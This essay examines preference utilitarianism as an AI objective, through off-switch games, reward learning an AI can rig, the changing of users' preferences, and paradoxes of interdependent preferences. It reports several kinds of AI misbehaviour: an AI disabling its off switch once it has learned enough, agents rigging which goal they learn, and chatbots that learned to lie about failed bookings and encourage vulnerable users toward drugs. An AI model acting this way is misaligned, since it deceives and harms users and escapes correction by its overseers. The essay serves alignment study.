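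If the AI had to choose immediately between red paperclips and yellow staples, it might prefer to be switched off, since the humans know which is right. But it can also keep itself running, find out which they prefer, and then fill the universe with it. Once it has learned all it can from them, it has no reason to let them stop it, and if it foresees this, it has a reason to resist now. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues acknowledged this loophole in 2016. In their game, the human's decision is the only source of information, and they noted that an AI with other sources might disable the switch, learn what it needs and then decide.

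Russell replied that the AI in this story could be so wrong only if its designers had given every other possibility a probability of zero. Updating by Bayes' theorem can never raise a probability from zero, but it can raise a very small one. Suppose the true hypothesis starts at odds of a million to one against, and each observation is ten times as likely if that hypothesis is true than if it is false. Six observations bring the odds to even. A wide prior therefore lets the AI correct errors that would be permanent under a narrow one.

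He also argued that the AI will stay cautious and ask permission as long as it might learn more. It should even propose "do nothing and keep observing" to the human first, unless that is certain to be harmless. Even if the AI's final estimate is slightly off and people get only 99.9 per cent of the satisfaction they could have had, they will probably still be much better off than if they had managed alone.

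Yudkowsky answered that an AI stops exploring when more evidence is no longer worth gathering, which may happen long before the AI is certain. He expects any learning rule people currently know how to write to settle on something far from what they value. If somebody found a perfect rule, the AI would be safe because it was right, but it would still not let anyone correct the rule.

According to the essay, the main question is whether an AI could have a wrong model of people that nothing can correct. Armstrong and Mindermann's result suggests that it could, even with a wide prior, because no behaviour would distinguish the resident who wants quiet from the self-defeating one who wants traffic.

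The AI's uncertainty would then last forever, but this would not always make it defer. Suppose it is stuck at 70 per cent confidence that the resident wants to sell her house, and it can learn nothing more from her answers. Selling is worth 0.7 × 10 + 0.3 × (−20) = 1. Asking her and obeying an answer no more informative than a coin toss is worth 0.5, so the AI sells. An uncertain AI has a reason to defer only if the person's decision contains information that it lacks and cannot get more easily elsewhere.

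Yudkowsky makes a separate prediction that the remaining error will be catastrophic, but he doesn't prove it in this exchange. An AI that had read a great deal of human writing would be unlikely to conclude that people want a universe of paperclips. But the resident would still have a problem if the AI made the smaller error of being wrongly 99 per cent sure about her house and also thought she was unreliable.

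### What an objection can change

When the AI applies Bayes' theorem, it considers only values of θ, each of which describes something the person might prefer. Her objection can change the probabilities of these values, but it cannot lead the AI to conclude that preferences are the wrong standard, because no value of θ represents that possibility.

This is the "reduction" that Sen and Williams described. If the resident says she would love to move but promised her mother never to sell the house, the AI can weigh the promise only as one more wish, and might sell it anyway.

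Russell defended his approach by comparing it to computing a square root. Someone who can't guess the root of a trillion-digit number can still make progress by writing down a method that finds it. This is a fair defence of estimating preferences instead of listing them by hand, but it assumes that everyone agrees on the aim, so it doesn't answer someone who objects to maximising preference satisfaction.

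She can still press the switch, and the designers can then build an AI with a different aim. The AI will allow this as long as it takes her action as evidence that stopping would better satisfy her preferences. Someone who rejects preference satisfaction altogether can therefore stop the AI, but only because it misunderstands her reason.

Even if a resident accepts the AI's aim and complains that it has misread her, the effect of her complaint depends on the AI's model of how she makes mistakes. If the AI treats her as confused whenever she is upset, her angriest objections will have the least effect. She can object to the model too, but the AI will use the same model to interpret that objection.

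### When many people share the switch

The off-switch theorem relies on a human who approves an action exactly when it is good by the AI's objective. If the objective includes everyone, there may be no affected person who does this. A rational resident of the valley street and a rational commuter may each approve whatever is good for themselves. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues mention a second human only as a complication for future work.

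In the road example, the AI's underestimate of the residents' losses put the valley route 200 units ahead. If one resident convinces the AI that she would lose 12 units instead of 8, that lead falls by 4, so it would take 50 such corrections to produce a tie. If its other estimates were sound, the AI would be right by its own standard to ignore the first resident who pressed the switch. But if no resident can stop the AI alone, somebody must decide who can stop it and on what evidence.

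Russell proposes that an AI learn each person's preferences separately, rather than be given one set of values for everybody. He told the magazine *Noema* that nobody he knows in the field thinks there is a single universal set to put in. The AI would still have to choose a single course of action, and in slides for the Future of Life Institute, Russell uses Harsanyi's weighted sum for this, on the condition that people share the same beliefs about the future.

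The slides cite a result by Critch, Russell and Desai that when people's beliefs differ, the weights on their preferences come to depend on whose predictions prove correct. Suppose a commuter thinks there is an 80 per cent chance that traffic will grow, a resident thinks the chance is 20 per cent, and their preferences start with equal weight. If traffic grows, the commuter's preferences will count four times as much as the resident's. Both might accept this in advance, because each expects to be right. It makes sense as a bargain, but a preference utilitarian has no obvious reason to give the resident's preferences less weight because she misjudged the traffic.

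People also have preferences about one another. Russell would keep those that come from caring about others and "zero out" those that come from sadism, pride or envy. Mutual concern still complicates the sum. If a resident would gain 5 units from a quiet street and 3 more from seeing the commuters stuck in traffic, the AI would count only the 5. Harsanyi excluded malicious preferences in much the same way, and Sen and Williams's answer to him applies here too.

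The AI would also have to recognise envy. Suppose the suburbs got a new park last year, and the residents of the valley street complain that they are now getting a main road. They may resent the suburbs or think the government is treating them unfairly, and they would write the same letters either way. If the designers have fixed the exclusion of envy in advance and the AI classifies the complaint as envy, it gives the complaint no weight, and it may treat a further letter calling this unfair as more envy.

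## An AI that can change the preferences it estimates

An AI that has misjudged what people want can do better either by correcting its estimate or by changing people's preferences to fit it. In May 2007 a member of Felicifia, an online forum for utilitarians, asked why a preference utilitarian wouldn't always change the preferences. If the aim is to make people's preferences and the universe match, the member reasoned, preferences are surely much easier to change.

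In the road example, the AI could build the valley road for the commuters and then persuade the residents that traffic makes a street feel alive. If the persuasion worked, the residents would have the road they had come to prefer, the commuters would get home sooner, and total preference satisfaction would be higher than on either route without the persuasion. The AI would have estimated everyone's preferences correctly. Better data would make the problem worse, because understanding people better would make it easier for the AI to persuade them.

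### Whose preferences go on the list

Wei Dai (2010), in *The Preference Utilitarian's Time Inconsistency Problem*, looked for a utility function that would rule this out. The obvious one for a preference utilitarian adds up the utilities of everyone who ever exists. Suppose the best road the AI can build gives ten residents 6 units of utility each. Ten people who love traffic would get 10 units each from a road that costs less, so the AI prefers a world with those ten people in it. It could bring about that world by killing the residents and creating replacements who love traffic, or by persuading the residents to love traffic.

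Wei Dai then restricted the sum to people who exist when the AI decides, and to the preferences they have at that moment. Creating easily pleased people no longer adds anything to the total. But whose preferences count changes as people die and others are born. Suppose today's residents want the hill left wild, and the AI expects the residents of 2060 to want houses on it. To satisfy today's preferences, the AI should stop its future self from acting on those of 2060. An AI that could modify itself would therefore rewrite its goal so that today's preferences counted for ever.

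A list fixed at one date would give the AI a stable goal, but the people alive on that arbitrary date would determine the whole future of the universe. Wei Dai doubted that anyone drawn to utilitarianism would want this version of it.

One commenter found the fixed list less alarming because many people alive now care about those who come later. That is true, but the residents of 2060 would then get what people today wanted for them, which may not be what they want themselves. Another commenter argued that a properly programmed AI would not rewrite its goal, because a goal that changes with the date is different from one frozen today. This argument works if the AI's goal today already gives weight to whatever the residents of 2060 will want, but that again gives the AI a reason to influence what they will want.

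Wei Dai also mentioned the economist Robin Hanson's idea of counting everyone who has lived, will live or could have lived. If every possible utility function gets equal weight, the sum is zero, because each has an opposite that cancels it.

Preferences also change during a person's life. A commenter described a friend who, while addicted to heroin, really did prefer it to passing his courses or staying alive. Fixing the list of people therefore doesn't settle which of their preferences the AI should count, and an AI that learns from people while it acts can affect the answer.

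### A child who chooses whom to ask

*Pitfalls of learning a reward function online* (Armstrong, Leike and colleagues, 2020) describes a child choosing between banking and medicine who does not yet know which to value. The reward is 10 if the child comes to value banking but only 1 if the child comes to value medicine, because success as a doctor is harder. The child will ask one parent and adopt whatever goal that parent names.

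Suppose the child believes that both parents will give the same answer, and that "banker" and "doctor" are equally likely. Asking either parent then reveals a fact that was already settled. Armstrong and colleagues call this kind of learning *uninfluenceable*, because the right goal depends only on how the world is and the learner cannot change that goal.

If the child knows that the mother will say "banker" and the father will say "doctor", the learning is *riggable*. The child can choose its goal by choosing which parent to ask, and it asks the mother because her answer leads to the higher reward. An AI could do the same by choosing between two questionnaires for the residents, if it knew that only one would make them report that they mind the noise.

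The child may also believe that each parent is equally likely to give either answer, whatever the other one says. The chance of ending up with banking is then one half whichever parent the child asks. Armstrong and colleagues call such learning *unriggable*, meaning that the average goal the learner expects to end up with is the same however it acts. In symbols,

Σ P(h | π) · E[R | h]

has the same value for every policy π. Here h is a possible sequence of actions and observations, and E[R | h] is the average of the reward functions that the learner might adopt after it.

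Unriggable learning can still be influenceable. Suppose that, unknown to the child, the mother would say "banker" and the father "doctor". The child will become certain that banking is right if it asks the mother, or that medicine is right if it asks the father. No fact about the world can make both conclusions right, so the child's choice of parent determines which one it reaches.

A chess example shows the harm that can result when an AI can influence the goal it learns. A coin toss decides whether the AI plays white or black, and normally its goal is for its own side to win. Before the toss, the AI can change this goal so that it wants its opponent to win. Either way, it has an even chance of wanting white to win, so the learning is unriggable. The AI still changes the goal, because losing a game on purpose is much easier than winning one.

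With riggable learning, an AI may even accept a loss of reward under every goal it is considering. Suppose asking the mother reduces the child's reward by 1, whichever career turns out to be right. The child still asks her, because that gives a reward of 10 − 1 = 9, while asking the father leads to medicine and a reward of 1. Armstrong and colleagues prove that an unriggable learner never gives up reward in this way, while any riggable learner would do so under some relabelling of its goals.

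They also tested the idea with simple learning agents on a grid of twelve squares. Money lay one step north of the agent and a stethoscope one step south. The father stood one step west and the mother two steps east, and each step reduced the score by 0.1. They treated the mother's answer as the correct goal. When both parents were going to say "doctor", the agent avoided them. Without asking, it gave each career equal weight, so it valued taking the money at ½ × 10 − 0.1 = 4.9. Under the correct goal, taking the money scored −0.1, while fetching the stethoscope would have scored 0.9.

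In another version, the agent knew that the mother would say "banker" and the father "doctor". It walked to the mother and back before taking the money, so it scored 9.5 instead of the 9.9 for going straight there. It already knew her answer, but only asking her could make that answer its goal. When each parent was equally likely to give either answer, the agent asked the father because he was closer. It expected to score 5.2 on average, but it scored 2.45 when judged by the mother's answer.

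As a remedy, Armstrong and colleagues propose defining the goal by what would have happened if the AI had not been there. They compare this to instructions in an envelope. An AI that must follow whatever somebody writes in the envelope in an hour's time can write the instructions itself. If it must instead follow what somebody would have written had nobody switched it on, it gains nothing by writing its own. In the grid experiments, agents with this kind of goal learned that the mother's answer was the one that counted and did not try to steer it.

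This solves the child's problem, but it has serious drawbacks. Armstrong and colleagues admit that if people can modify a learning process while it is running, it will almost certainly be riggable. An assistance game lets people correct the AI as it works, so the remedy removes some of what made that design attractive. The designers would also have to specify in advance exactly what counts as asking somebody. And if the AI has to follow what the residents would have wanted without it, it must ignore them when they change their minds for good reasons because of something it helped them learn.

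### Scoring a life by preferences that change

Armstrong and colleagues assume that there is one correct goal for the AI to learn. Carroll, Foote and colleagues (2024), in *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions*, drop this assumption. In their model, a person's current preferences, beliefs and emotions make up a state θ, which can change at every step like anything else in the world. The chance of each next state depends partly on what the AI does:

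T(sₜ₊₁, θₜ₊₁ | sₜ, θₜ, aₜ)

Here s is the rest of the world, a is the AI's action, and t numbers the steps. Each θ comes with its own reward function, so the same event can be good by the person's old preferences and bad by the new ones. To add up the rewards over H steps,

Σ R_θ(sₜ, aₜ, sₜ₊₁),

somebody has to decide which θ to use at each step.

Suppose an AI can show Bob conspiracy theories. At the moment he doesn't want to see them, and showing him one is worth −100. But it would turn him into a conspiracy theorist, and every one he saw after that would be worth +100 to him. If the AI scores each step by the preferences Bob has at the time, and doing nothing is worth 0, showing him conspiracy theories for H steps gives

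−100 + 100(H − 1)

This is positive once H is more than 2, so an AI that plans at least three steps ahead converts him. Carroll and colleagues prove a more general version for permanent changes of preference. If a person's average reward is higher after the change than it could be otherwise, an AI that plans far enough ahead will bring the change about, however much reward is lost at first.

Making the AI shortsighted would prevent this in Bob's case but can cause other problems. For example, clickbait gets more clicks at first but later makes people trust the recommendations less. An AI that looks only one step ahead always chooses clickbait, while one that looks further ahead avoids it.

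Using Bob's first preferences throughout would also protect him, but only because he starts out disliking conspiracy theories. If he already believed in them when the AI arrived, the AI would keep him believing, and would convert him back if he lost interest. An AI with this objective can even make people miserable. Carroll and colleagues adapt a case from the philosopher Derek Parfit, in which a man called Derek wants above all to be a poet, though poetry would not make him happy. The AI encourages him and he becomes a poet, but he hates it and now values it at −10 per step. The AI should still keep him writing if its objective is to satisfy his original ambition.

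Carroll and colleagues compare eight objectives, and each has a weakness of one kind or the other:

| What the AI uses to score events | Main weakness |
|---|---|
| The person's preferences at each moment | The AI gains by making the person easier to please |
| Their preferences at the end | The AI can disregard all their earlier objections |
| Their preferences at the start | The AI may hold them to goals they would have outgrown |
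| The preferences they would have had at each moment without the AI | The AI cannot help them to better preferences, and may still push Derek into poetry |
| Their preferences at each moment, provided these change exactly as they would have without the AI | Often the AI can do little or nothing |
| Their preferences now, looking one step ahead | The AI still chooses clickbait, and is less capable |
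| One set of preferences that the designers consider correct | The designers have to make a moral choice |
| All the preferences the person could come to have, none of which may do worse than if the AI did nothing | Often only doing nothing qualifies |

The last objective is the most cautious. It allows the AI to change people only if every version of them would be at least as well off as without the AI. The Bob who dislikes conspiracy theories would object to seeing even one, so the AI does nothing in his case. A government that applied this rule to the valley could hardly build any road.

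The mathematics doesn't show which influence is good either. The numbers in Bob's case could equally describe a boy who hates his first piano lesson and loves every lesson after it, and many people would then want the AI to go ahead. Carroll and colleagues also assume that the AI knows everyone's possible preferences and exactly how they would change, so Hare's archangel would face the same choice between the eight objectives, and knowing everything about Bob would not help it choose.

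They are still cautiously hopeful, because people manage to help friends whose preferences change without a general theory of how to do it. The comparison is only partly reassuring, because a friend who pushes too hard affects one person, who can cut off contact, whereas a single AI system may be advising millions of people at once.

### Chatbots that learned to please

Researchers have seen AI systems learn to influence the people who rate them, though mostly in simulations. In *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024) trained a small language model, Llama-3-8B-Instruct, on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings from users simulated by language models. The model had been through safety training and at first behaved well in most of the tests, but within a few rounds of training it behaved badly in all of them.

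In one test, users asked the chatbot to book a trip, but the booking tool returned an error that they couldn't see. Users tended to give bad ratings when the chatbot admitted the error, so it learned to claim that it had made the booking, or to ask whether the user really wanted to go to New York in this weather. In another test, users told a chatbot therapist that they felt tempted by drugs, violence or theft. They gave good ratings when it encouraged them, so it learned to do that.

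Most real people would not reward a therapist for that, so Williams and colleagues repeated the therapy test with a group in which only 2 per cent of users did. Their background information implied that these users were gullible or too dependent on the therapist. The chatbot learned to identify and encourage them, while giving everyone else sensible advice. An average over all users would have hidden most of the harm.

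The attempted remedies only partly worked. Adding safety training throughout reduced the harmful behaviour a little, but the chatbots' scores on safety tests overstated the improvement. Having other language models filter out bad conversations worked somewhat better, but the chatbots sometimes learned subtler forms of manipulation.

These experiments are strong evidence that training on ratings can produce manipulation, but weaker evidence that chatbots change what people want. The traveller who gives the lie a thumbs-up, for example, still wants a ticket. One test came closer to showing preference change. Its users were unsure whether to try something harmful, such as smoking. The chatbot learned to leave out the risks, and more users went ahead, enjoyed it and gave higher ratings for the rest of the conversation. Williams and colleagues call this set-up unrealistic, since everyone who took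 the risk had a good experience. But an AI that measured satisfaction by people's latest preferences could count the new smokers as a success.

In April 2025 OpenAI withdrew an update to GPT-4o, a model behind ChatGPT, because it flattered users too much. Flattery appeals to people's existing wish for approval, often at the expense of their wish for the truth. A preference utilitarian can therefore object to it without relying on any standard besides people's preferences, at least until people become so used to flattery that they no longer want the truth.

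Studies of real people provide some evidence that software can change their moods and opinions. *Constructive Alignment* (Kanwal and Tran, 2026) cites an experiment in which Facebook altered what 689,003 users saw, and the emotions those users expressed shifted. It also cites a randomised study from before the 2018 American elections, in which people who gave up Facebook followed the news less, became less polarised and reported greater well-being. Both results suggest that an AI can't treat what people tell it as independent of what it has shown them, though neither shows that a platform gave anyone lasting new preferences.

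### When is it right to change what someone wants?

Changing a person's preferences sometimes seems the kindest thing to do. In *Two Ways to Satisfy (and No Way to Satisfy Utilitarians)*, Zinke describes a teenager who longs to be a pop star but has a terrible voice. Singing lessons won't help, so her parents might interest her in painting or sport, or introduce her to punk. Zinke also describes a couple who can afford only one honeymoon and want to spend it together, though one prefers the sea and the other the mountains. A friend who persuaded one of them to share the other's preference would help them both.

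Zinke then imagines a preference adjustment machine. It deletes every preference the world doesn't satisfy and replaces it with an intense desire for whatever is the case. If the number of fish in the Amazon is even, everybody connected to the machine passionately wants it to be even. Preference satisfaction could hardly be higher, so preference utilitarianism seems to require connecting everyone.

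People would object that they don't want anyone tampering with their preferences. Zinke answers that the machine can remove that preference first. A resident may want quiet and also want nobody to change that wish. If the machine deletes the second wish first, she won't object when it deletes her wish for quiet. She might also have a wish that nobody interfere with that very wish. The machine would have to frustrate this one, but the gain in other satisfied preferences could outweigh that loss.

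This answer assumes that a wish stops counting once the person no longer has it. If the resident's old wish to be left alone still counts, the machine frustrates it by changing her later, whatever the order of the deletions. Like Wei Dai's lists, Zinke's machine therefore raises the question of whether the AI should go by the preferences people have when it decides or by those they will have afterwards.

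A sensible rule would be to satisfy people's existing preferences first, and change them only when that is impossible. Under this rule, the parents could steer their daughter towards punk, but nobody would be put in the machine. Zinke objects that a preference utilitarian has no reason to adopt it. If only total satisfaction matters, existing preferences deserve no priority over ones the AI could create. The natural reasons for the rule are that people should form their own preferences, or that the machine would destroy who they are, and both appeal to a value other than preference satisfaction. The rule is also less strict than it looks. The valley residents and the commuters can't all have what they want, so the AI could claim that it is entitled to change some of their preferences.

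One response is to change the theory. *Utilitarianism and the replaceability of desires and attachments* adapts a case from the philosopher Richard Arneson, who imagines a pill that would make him give up his spouse, his friends, philosophy and mountain biking. In the adapted version, he would spend his days reading about science instead and would be more satisfied over his lifetime. The essay argues that if he would rather not take the pill, taking it is worse for him. The preferences it would satisfy will exist only if he takes it, so he has no reason to cater to them. On this "preference-affecting" view, satisfying a preference is good, but creating a new one to satisfy it is neutral.

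One version of the view counts only preferences that will exist whatever the AI does. In the case of the persuasion campaign in the valley, the residents' love of traffic would not count, because it would exist only if the AI created it, while their wish for quiet would count in full. But over fifty years almost every preference in the valley will depend in some way on which road the AI builds. The preferences that would exist regardless are mostly those people hold today, which brings back the list fixed at one date. The essay accepts a related consequence, that preventing human extinction would matter less, because satisfying future people's preferences would not be a reason to bring them into existence.

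In *Preference Change and Interpersonal Comparisons of Welfare*, Voorhoeve argues that no way of choosing between old and new preferences is satisfactory. His example is Paul, a struggling artist who could go to business school and become a successful banker with a banker's values. Paul now gives a score of 1 to the best life he can imagine, that of a successful artist who cares about art, and 0 to the worst, that of a struggling artist who cares only about banking. He gives his present life 0.8, meaning that he would swap it for a gamble with an 80 per cent chance of the best life and a 20 per cent chance of the worst. He gives the banker's life 0.3, but would give it 1 if he became a banker.

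If the AI scores each life by the values Paul would have in it, business school scores 1 and staying an artist scores 0.8. His present wish to remain someone who cares about art then counts only if keeping it would leave him more satisfied. If the AI scores both lives by his present values, staying an artist scores 0.8 and business school scores 0.3. But if he became a banker anyway, the AI would judge his life by values he no longer held, and would count turning him back into an artist as an improvement even if he hated the idea. Averaging his values, weighted by how long he holds each set, has both faults. If Paul had spent thirty years as an artist and ten as a banker, the average would imply that he would benefit from evening classes in art appreciation, even though he considered them a waste of time.

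Comparing 0.8 with 1 is also a problem because each number comes from a scale on which Paul sets the best life at 1 and the worst at 0, and the best and worst lives may change with his values. Paul's scales at thirty and fifty lack a common unit, as did those of the lecturer and his students.

Voorhoeve leaves aside preferences that people form under coercion, oppression or severe hardship, so these difficulties arise even when the change is innocent. Voorhoeve suggests measuring how well people's lives go by a list of goods that people with different values can recognise, such as health, leisure, family life and the development of their abilities. The list would also include whatever helps people to keep or develop the values they want to have. Critics usually object that such a list overrides people's own view of what is good for them. Voorhoeve replies that once people's values can change,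 preference satisfaction also overrides one of their views. This is a good reply, but someone would still have to decide how much each item on the list is worth.

### A budget for influence

Kanwal and Tran accept that AI systems will change people's preferences and propose to limit by how much. They start from a baseline policy π₀, a way of acting that serves as the standard of comparison. The influence of the AI's own policy π at time t is the distance d between the preferences it expects people to have under each:

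Δ(t) = d(E_π[θₜ], E_π₀[θₜ])

The AI may use a policy only if the sum of these distances stays within a budget B and no single distance exceeds a limit δ.

Suppose a resident rates the importance of quiet at 6 out of 10 and would keep doing so under the baseline. Under the AI's policy, her rating is likely to fall to 5.5, 5 and 4.5 over three months. The distances from the baseline are 0.5, 1 and 1.5, totalling 3. With a total budget of 4 and a monthly limit of 1, the policy stays within the budget but breaks the limit in the third month, so the AI may not use it.

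This improves on forbidding all influence because it leaves the AI some room to inform and advise. But the formula compares expected preferences, so a policy equally likely to move the resident's rating down to 3 or up to 9 has an expected rating of 6 and uses none of the budget. If the designers also averaged over users, a chatbot could do almost anything to a gullible 2 per cent and stay within the limit. Kanwal and Tran describe δ as a limit on speed, but in the formula it limits the distance from the baseline, so it would allow a sudden jump of 0.9 and forbid a gradual drift that eventually reached 1.1.

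Kanwal and Tran add other conditions to the budget. For example, the AI should not increase people's factual errors, and people should be able to endorse afterwards what it has done. The first condition would rule out many of the lies in Williams and colleagues' tests. The second relies on people's final preferences, so an AI could meet it by making people approve of what it had done to them, and the budget would have to prevent that. Kanwal and Tran also want the AI to promote "objective dimensions of human flourishing", so their aim is not purely preference satisfaction.

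The proposal depends on the baseline, which Kanwal and Tran leave open. They would compare some systems with minimal intervention, and might compare an AI tutor with a human one. They concede that a baseline of no intervention is wrong where people's existing preferences involve addiction, discrimination or violence. Helping an addict to stop wanting heroin should not use up the budget in the same way as making someone want it. But telling these cases apart requires somebody to judge which preferences are bad.

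Even an uncontroversial baseline would be hard to estimate, because nobody can observe what the residents would have wanted without the AI. While AI systems are rare, researchers can study similar towns that do not use them, but eventually there may be none left. Using today's preferences as the baseline would not work for long either. *AI Value Alignment for Evolving Social Norms* (2026) points out that values change anyway, through cultural drift, generational change and sudden changes in people's surroundings. An AI that tried to hold people to their 2026 preferences would influence them more every year.

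Ruan (2026) warns in *A New Theory of Value for Post-AGI Economics* that an AI can become very good at satisfying wants it helped to create. Ruan includes the baseline among the choices people should make openly before they measure any benefit. The people best placed to choose the baseline often have a stake in it. A company that sells advertising would gain from a baseline in which people already spend their evenings on its app. The government that wants the valley road might choose one in which its publicity campaign had already taken place. If the AI chose the baseline itself, it could pick whichever one left it the most freedom to act.

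The residents have a better claim to choose, if somebody asks them before the AI starts influencing them. Some may want an AI that never tries to change their minds, and others may want one that argues with them whenever it thinks they are wrong. Their answers would be preferences about how the AI should treat their preferences, so the AI would also have to decide how to count those.

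## Counting preferences about how preferences are counted

The resident who wants only whichever route has the highest total makes the AI's calculation depend on its own result. Wishes about other people's preferences, or about how the AI counts them, can do the same. Such a calculation may have one sensible answer, several, or none.

### Alice and the convert

Suppose an AI can bring about either A or B, and only two people are affected. Alice gives A a score of 10 and B a score of 5. Carl gives A 3 and B 6. Carl then becomes a preference utilitarian and decides to want whatever is best for both of them, so he replaces each of his scores with the average of his and Alice's. He now gives A 6.5 and B 5.5. But this changes the average, so he has to repeat the process, and on the second round he gets 8.25 and 5.25. Each round halves the distance between them, and after t rounds his scores are

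A: 10 − 7/2ᵗ  B: 5 + 1/2ᵗ

Carl ends up with Alice's values because she never revises hers, and he would do so wherever he started.

The process can also change the decision. If Carl had started with 3 for A and 12 for B, the totals would have been 13 and 17, so B would have been better. After one round of averaging, he gives A 6.5 and B 8.5, the totals become 16.5 and 13.5, and A is better. Carl loses because he took Alice's preferences into account and she ignored his. Bernard Williams similarly objected that utilitarianism requires people to give up the projects they care about most whenever the total favours another option.

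It might seem that several people like Alice, all wanting different things, would keep the converts from ever settling. In fact the converts do settle. After the first round they all share one score x for A. If there are m converts and k people who never revise, and those k people's scores add up to K, each later round changes x to

x′ = (mx + K) / (m + k)

The revisers' score x stops changing when it equals K/k, the average score of the people who never revise. If Alice gives A 10 and Ben gives it 4, and neither revises, Carl's score rises from 3 to 5.67, then 6.56, and approaches 7. If a thousand people revised and only Alice didn't, they would all end up with her values, though it would take them about 700 rounds to get halfway.

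If everyone is a convert, they all adopt the average in the first round and stay there. But they would also stay at any other scores they all shared. If an advertising campaign moved all of them to a score of 2 for A, more averaging would not return them to the original average.

### Romeo, Juliet and double counting

People don't have to be utilitarians to have preferences that depend on each other's. *Love and Spaghetti, The Opportunity Cost of Virtue* poses a puzzle about Romeo and Juliet, who love spaghetti and each other. Suppose Romeo has a plate of spaghetti worth 1 unit to him and Juliet has none. Each of them also gains *a* times the other's total utility:

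U(Romeo) = 1 + a · U(Juliet)

U(Juliet) = 0 + a · U(Romeo)

Solving the two equations gives 1/(1 − a²) for Romeo and a/(1 − a²) for Juliet. If *a* is 0.5, he has 4/3 and she has 2/3. Adding up the gains one at a time gives the same totals. Juliet gains 0.5 from Romeo's dinner, he gains 0.25 from her pleasure, she gains 0.125 from his, and the gains keep shrinking toward zero.

If *a* is 2, the equations give Romeo −1/3 and Juliet −2/3. Romeo has his dinner and a lover who is delighted for him, yet his utility is negative. Ray and Vohra (2020), in *Games of Love and Hate*, call this kind of solution absurd. It arises because the gains passed back and forth are now 2, 4, 8 and so on, and never settle. If *a* is 1, there is no solution, since Romeo's utility would have to be 1 more than Juliet's and also equal to it. Ray and Vohra also describe a pair in which each person's utility is the square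 root of the other's. Both could then have 0 or both could have 1, so the same facts fit a happy couple and an unhappy one.

For two people who wish each other well, the solution is sensible if the product of their two multiples is less than 1. A mother can gain 2 units from every unit her son gains, as long as he gains less than half a unit from each of hers. In a larger group, it is enough that each person's multiples for everyone else add up to less than 1. Bergstrom worked out the general theory in *Systems of Benevolent Utility Functions* (1999) and extended it to families with an endless line of descendants.

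But even a sensible solution distorts the AI's sum. If two people each have a multiple of *a*, their combined utility is 1/(1 − a) times what it would be if they cared only about themselves. Suppose noise from the valley road would lower each resident's utility by 12 units, before counting their concern for each other. Two strangers would lose 24 units between them, while a couple with a multiple of 0.5 would lose 48, so an AI that added up these figures would tend to build roads near people whom nobody cares about.

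*Interdependent Altruistic Preference Models* (Simon, Saari and Keller, 2020) shows that analysts can usually untangle such mutual concern. It also reports an argument by Bell and Keeney for using only the value each person places on their own outcomes, which avoids double counting. Untangling the equations doesn't address that argument, because the couple's 48 units are already the result of doing so. The paper models what altruistic people prefer and leaves open what would be best for society.

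Bell and Keeney's rule can also be defended by appealing only to what altruistic people want. Suppose a husband and wife are thinking of buying a car for $10,000. Each would pay $4,000 for their own use of it and another $2,000 for the other's enjoyment. These amounts add up to $12,000, which is more than the price, but their own use is worth only $8,000 in total. However they planned to split the price, they could skip the car and divide the $10,000 so that both were better off. Since each wants the other to be well off, both would prefer that. The $12,000 includes each one's pleasure at seeing the other drive but leaves out their regret at seeing the other pay.

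### Wanting to be badly off

A single person's preferences can also form a loop. Skow (2009), in *Preferentism and the Paradox of Desire*, examines the theory that people are well off to the extent that they get what they want. On this theory, a person's welfare at any moment is the total strength of their satisfied desires minus that of their frustrated ones. Suppose a man wants a cold beer, salty peanuts and warm weather, and mostly doesn't get them, so these desires give him a total of −6. He also wants, with a strength of 10, to be badly off, which means having a negative total.

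If this last desire is satisfied, his total is 10 − 6 = 4, which makes him well off, so the desire is frustrated. If it is frustrated, his total is −10 − 6 = −16, which makes him badly off, so the desire is satisfied. An AI that tried to score his life would go back and forth between 4 and −16.

One way out is to deny that anyone can have such a desire. On some accounts, to want something is to be disposed to bring about certain states of the world, and here nobody can consistently say which states those are. The man may claim to want to be badly off, but perhaps he really wants all his ordinary desires to be frustrated. Skow finds this strained, since a self-loathing man in a bar may know perfectly well what he wants. Denying the desire also has an odd consequence. Suppose he wants peanuts with a strength of 20 and is eating some. Subtracting 10 for his frustrated desire to be badly off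 leaves a total of 10, so there is no contradiction. But if his appetite for peanuts then falls below 10, he has to stop wanting to be badly off, though all he has noticed is that he is getting full.

The denial would also have to cover pairs of people. Suppose A's only desire is for B to be well off, and B's only desire is for A to be badly off. If A gets what she wants, B is well off, so B must have got what he wants. That means A is badly off, even though she got the only thing she wants. Assuming that A doesn't get what she wants leads to a similar contradiction. Each desire is possible on its own, and it would be strange if one person's desire made it impossible for a stranger to have the other.

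A theory based on idealised preferences might avoid the paradox, because a well-informed person who was thinking clearly might not want to be badly off. Skow prefers to keep people's actual desires and let satisfaction come in degrees, from 1 for complete satisfaction to −1 for complete frustration. Suppose a person's total, W, can range from −M to M, and his desire to be badly off is satisfied to degree −W/M. Then

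W = −6 + 10 × (−W/M)

and so W = −6M/(M + 10). If M is 30, his total is −4.5. The desire is satisfied to degree 0.15, which adds 1.5 to the original −6 and leaves him badly off, as he wanted. Other gradual scales work too, because as W rises the right-hand side falls smoothly and the two must meet somewhere.

This solves the logical problem, but it requires an AI to know the scale. With M at 10 the man's total would be −3, and with M at 90 it would be −5.4. Skow doubts that people can discover by reflection how far each situation satisfies a desire of theirs, so asking the man might not help. The solution also rules out a desire with a sharp cut-off, satisfied completely at any total below zero and not at all otherwise. For readers who think such desires are possible, Skow suggests keeping satisfaction all or nothing but letting people be better off the closer they come to getting what they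 want.

The opposite case has more than one consistent answer. If a person's only desire is to be well off, the original theory lets us suppose either that he is well off, which satisfies the desire, or that he is badly off, which frustrates it. Skow is willing to say that there may be no fact about how well off this person is. But adding his welfare to that of other people requires a number, so an AI whose objective is the weighted sum could not leave the question open.

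### A public that wants to vote

Preferences about procedure are far more common than a wish to be badly off. In the road example, the valley route is 200 units worse overall, but it would win a vote by 1,000 commuters to 100 residents. Suppose each of the 1,100 people also values deciding by vote at 0.5 units, whichever route wins. Holding the vote then adds 550 units and loses 200, so an AI that maximises preference satisfaction should hold it and build the valley route.

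So far the AI does not need to abandon its objective, because it holds the vote to satisfy people's preferences. It also has a reason not to cheat. If it secretly changed the result to the hill, people would be just as happy with the process, but their wish for a real vote would be frustrated, as the diary owner's wish for privacy was.

The harder case is a public that does not want any AI to govern by adding up preferences. They want the AI to be bound by the results of votes, so they would not be satisfied if it would stop holding votes as soon as something else would produce a higher total. If their wish is strong enough to outweigh the worse decisions that may follow, the AI's own objective requires it to give way to a system with a different objective.

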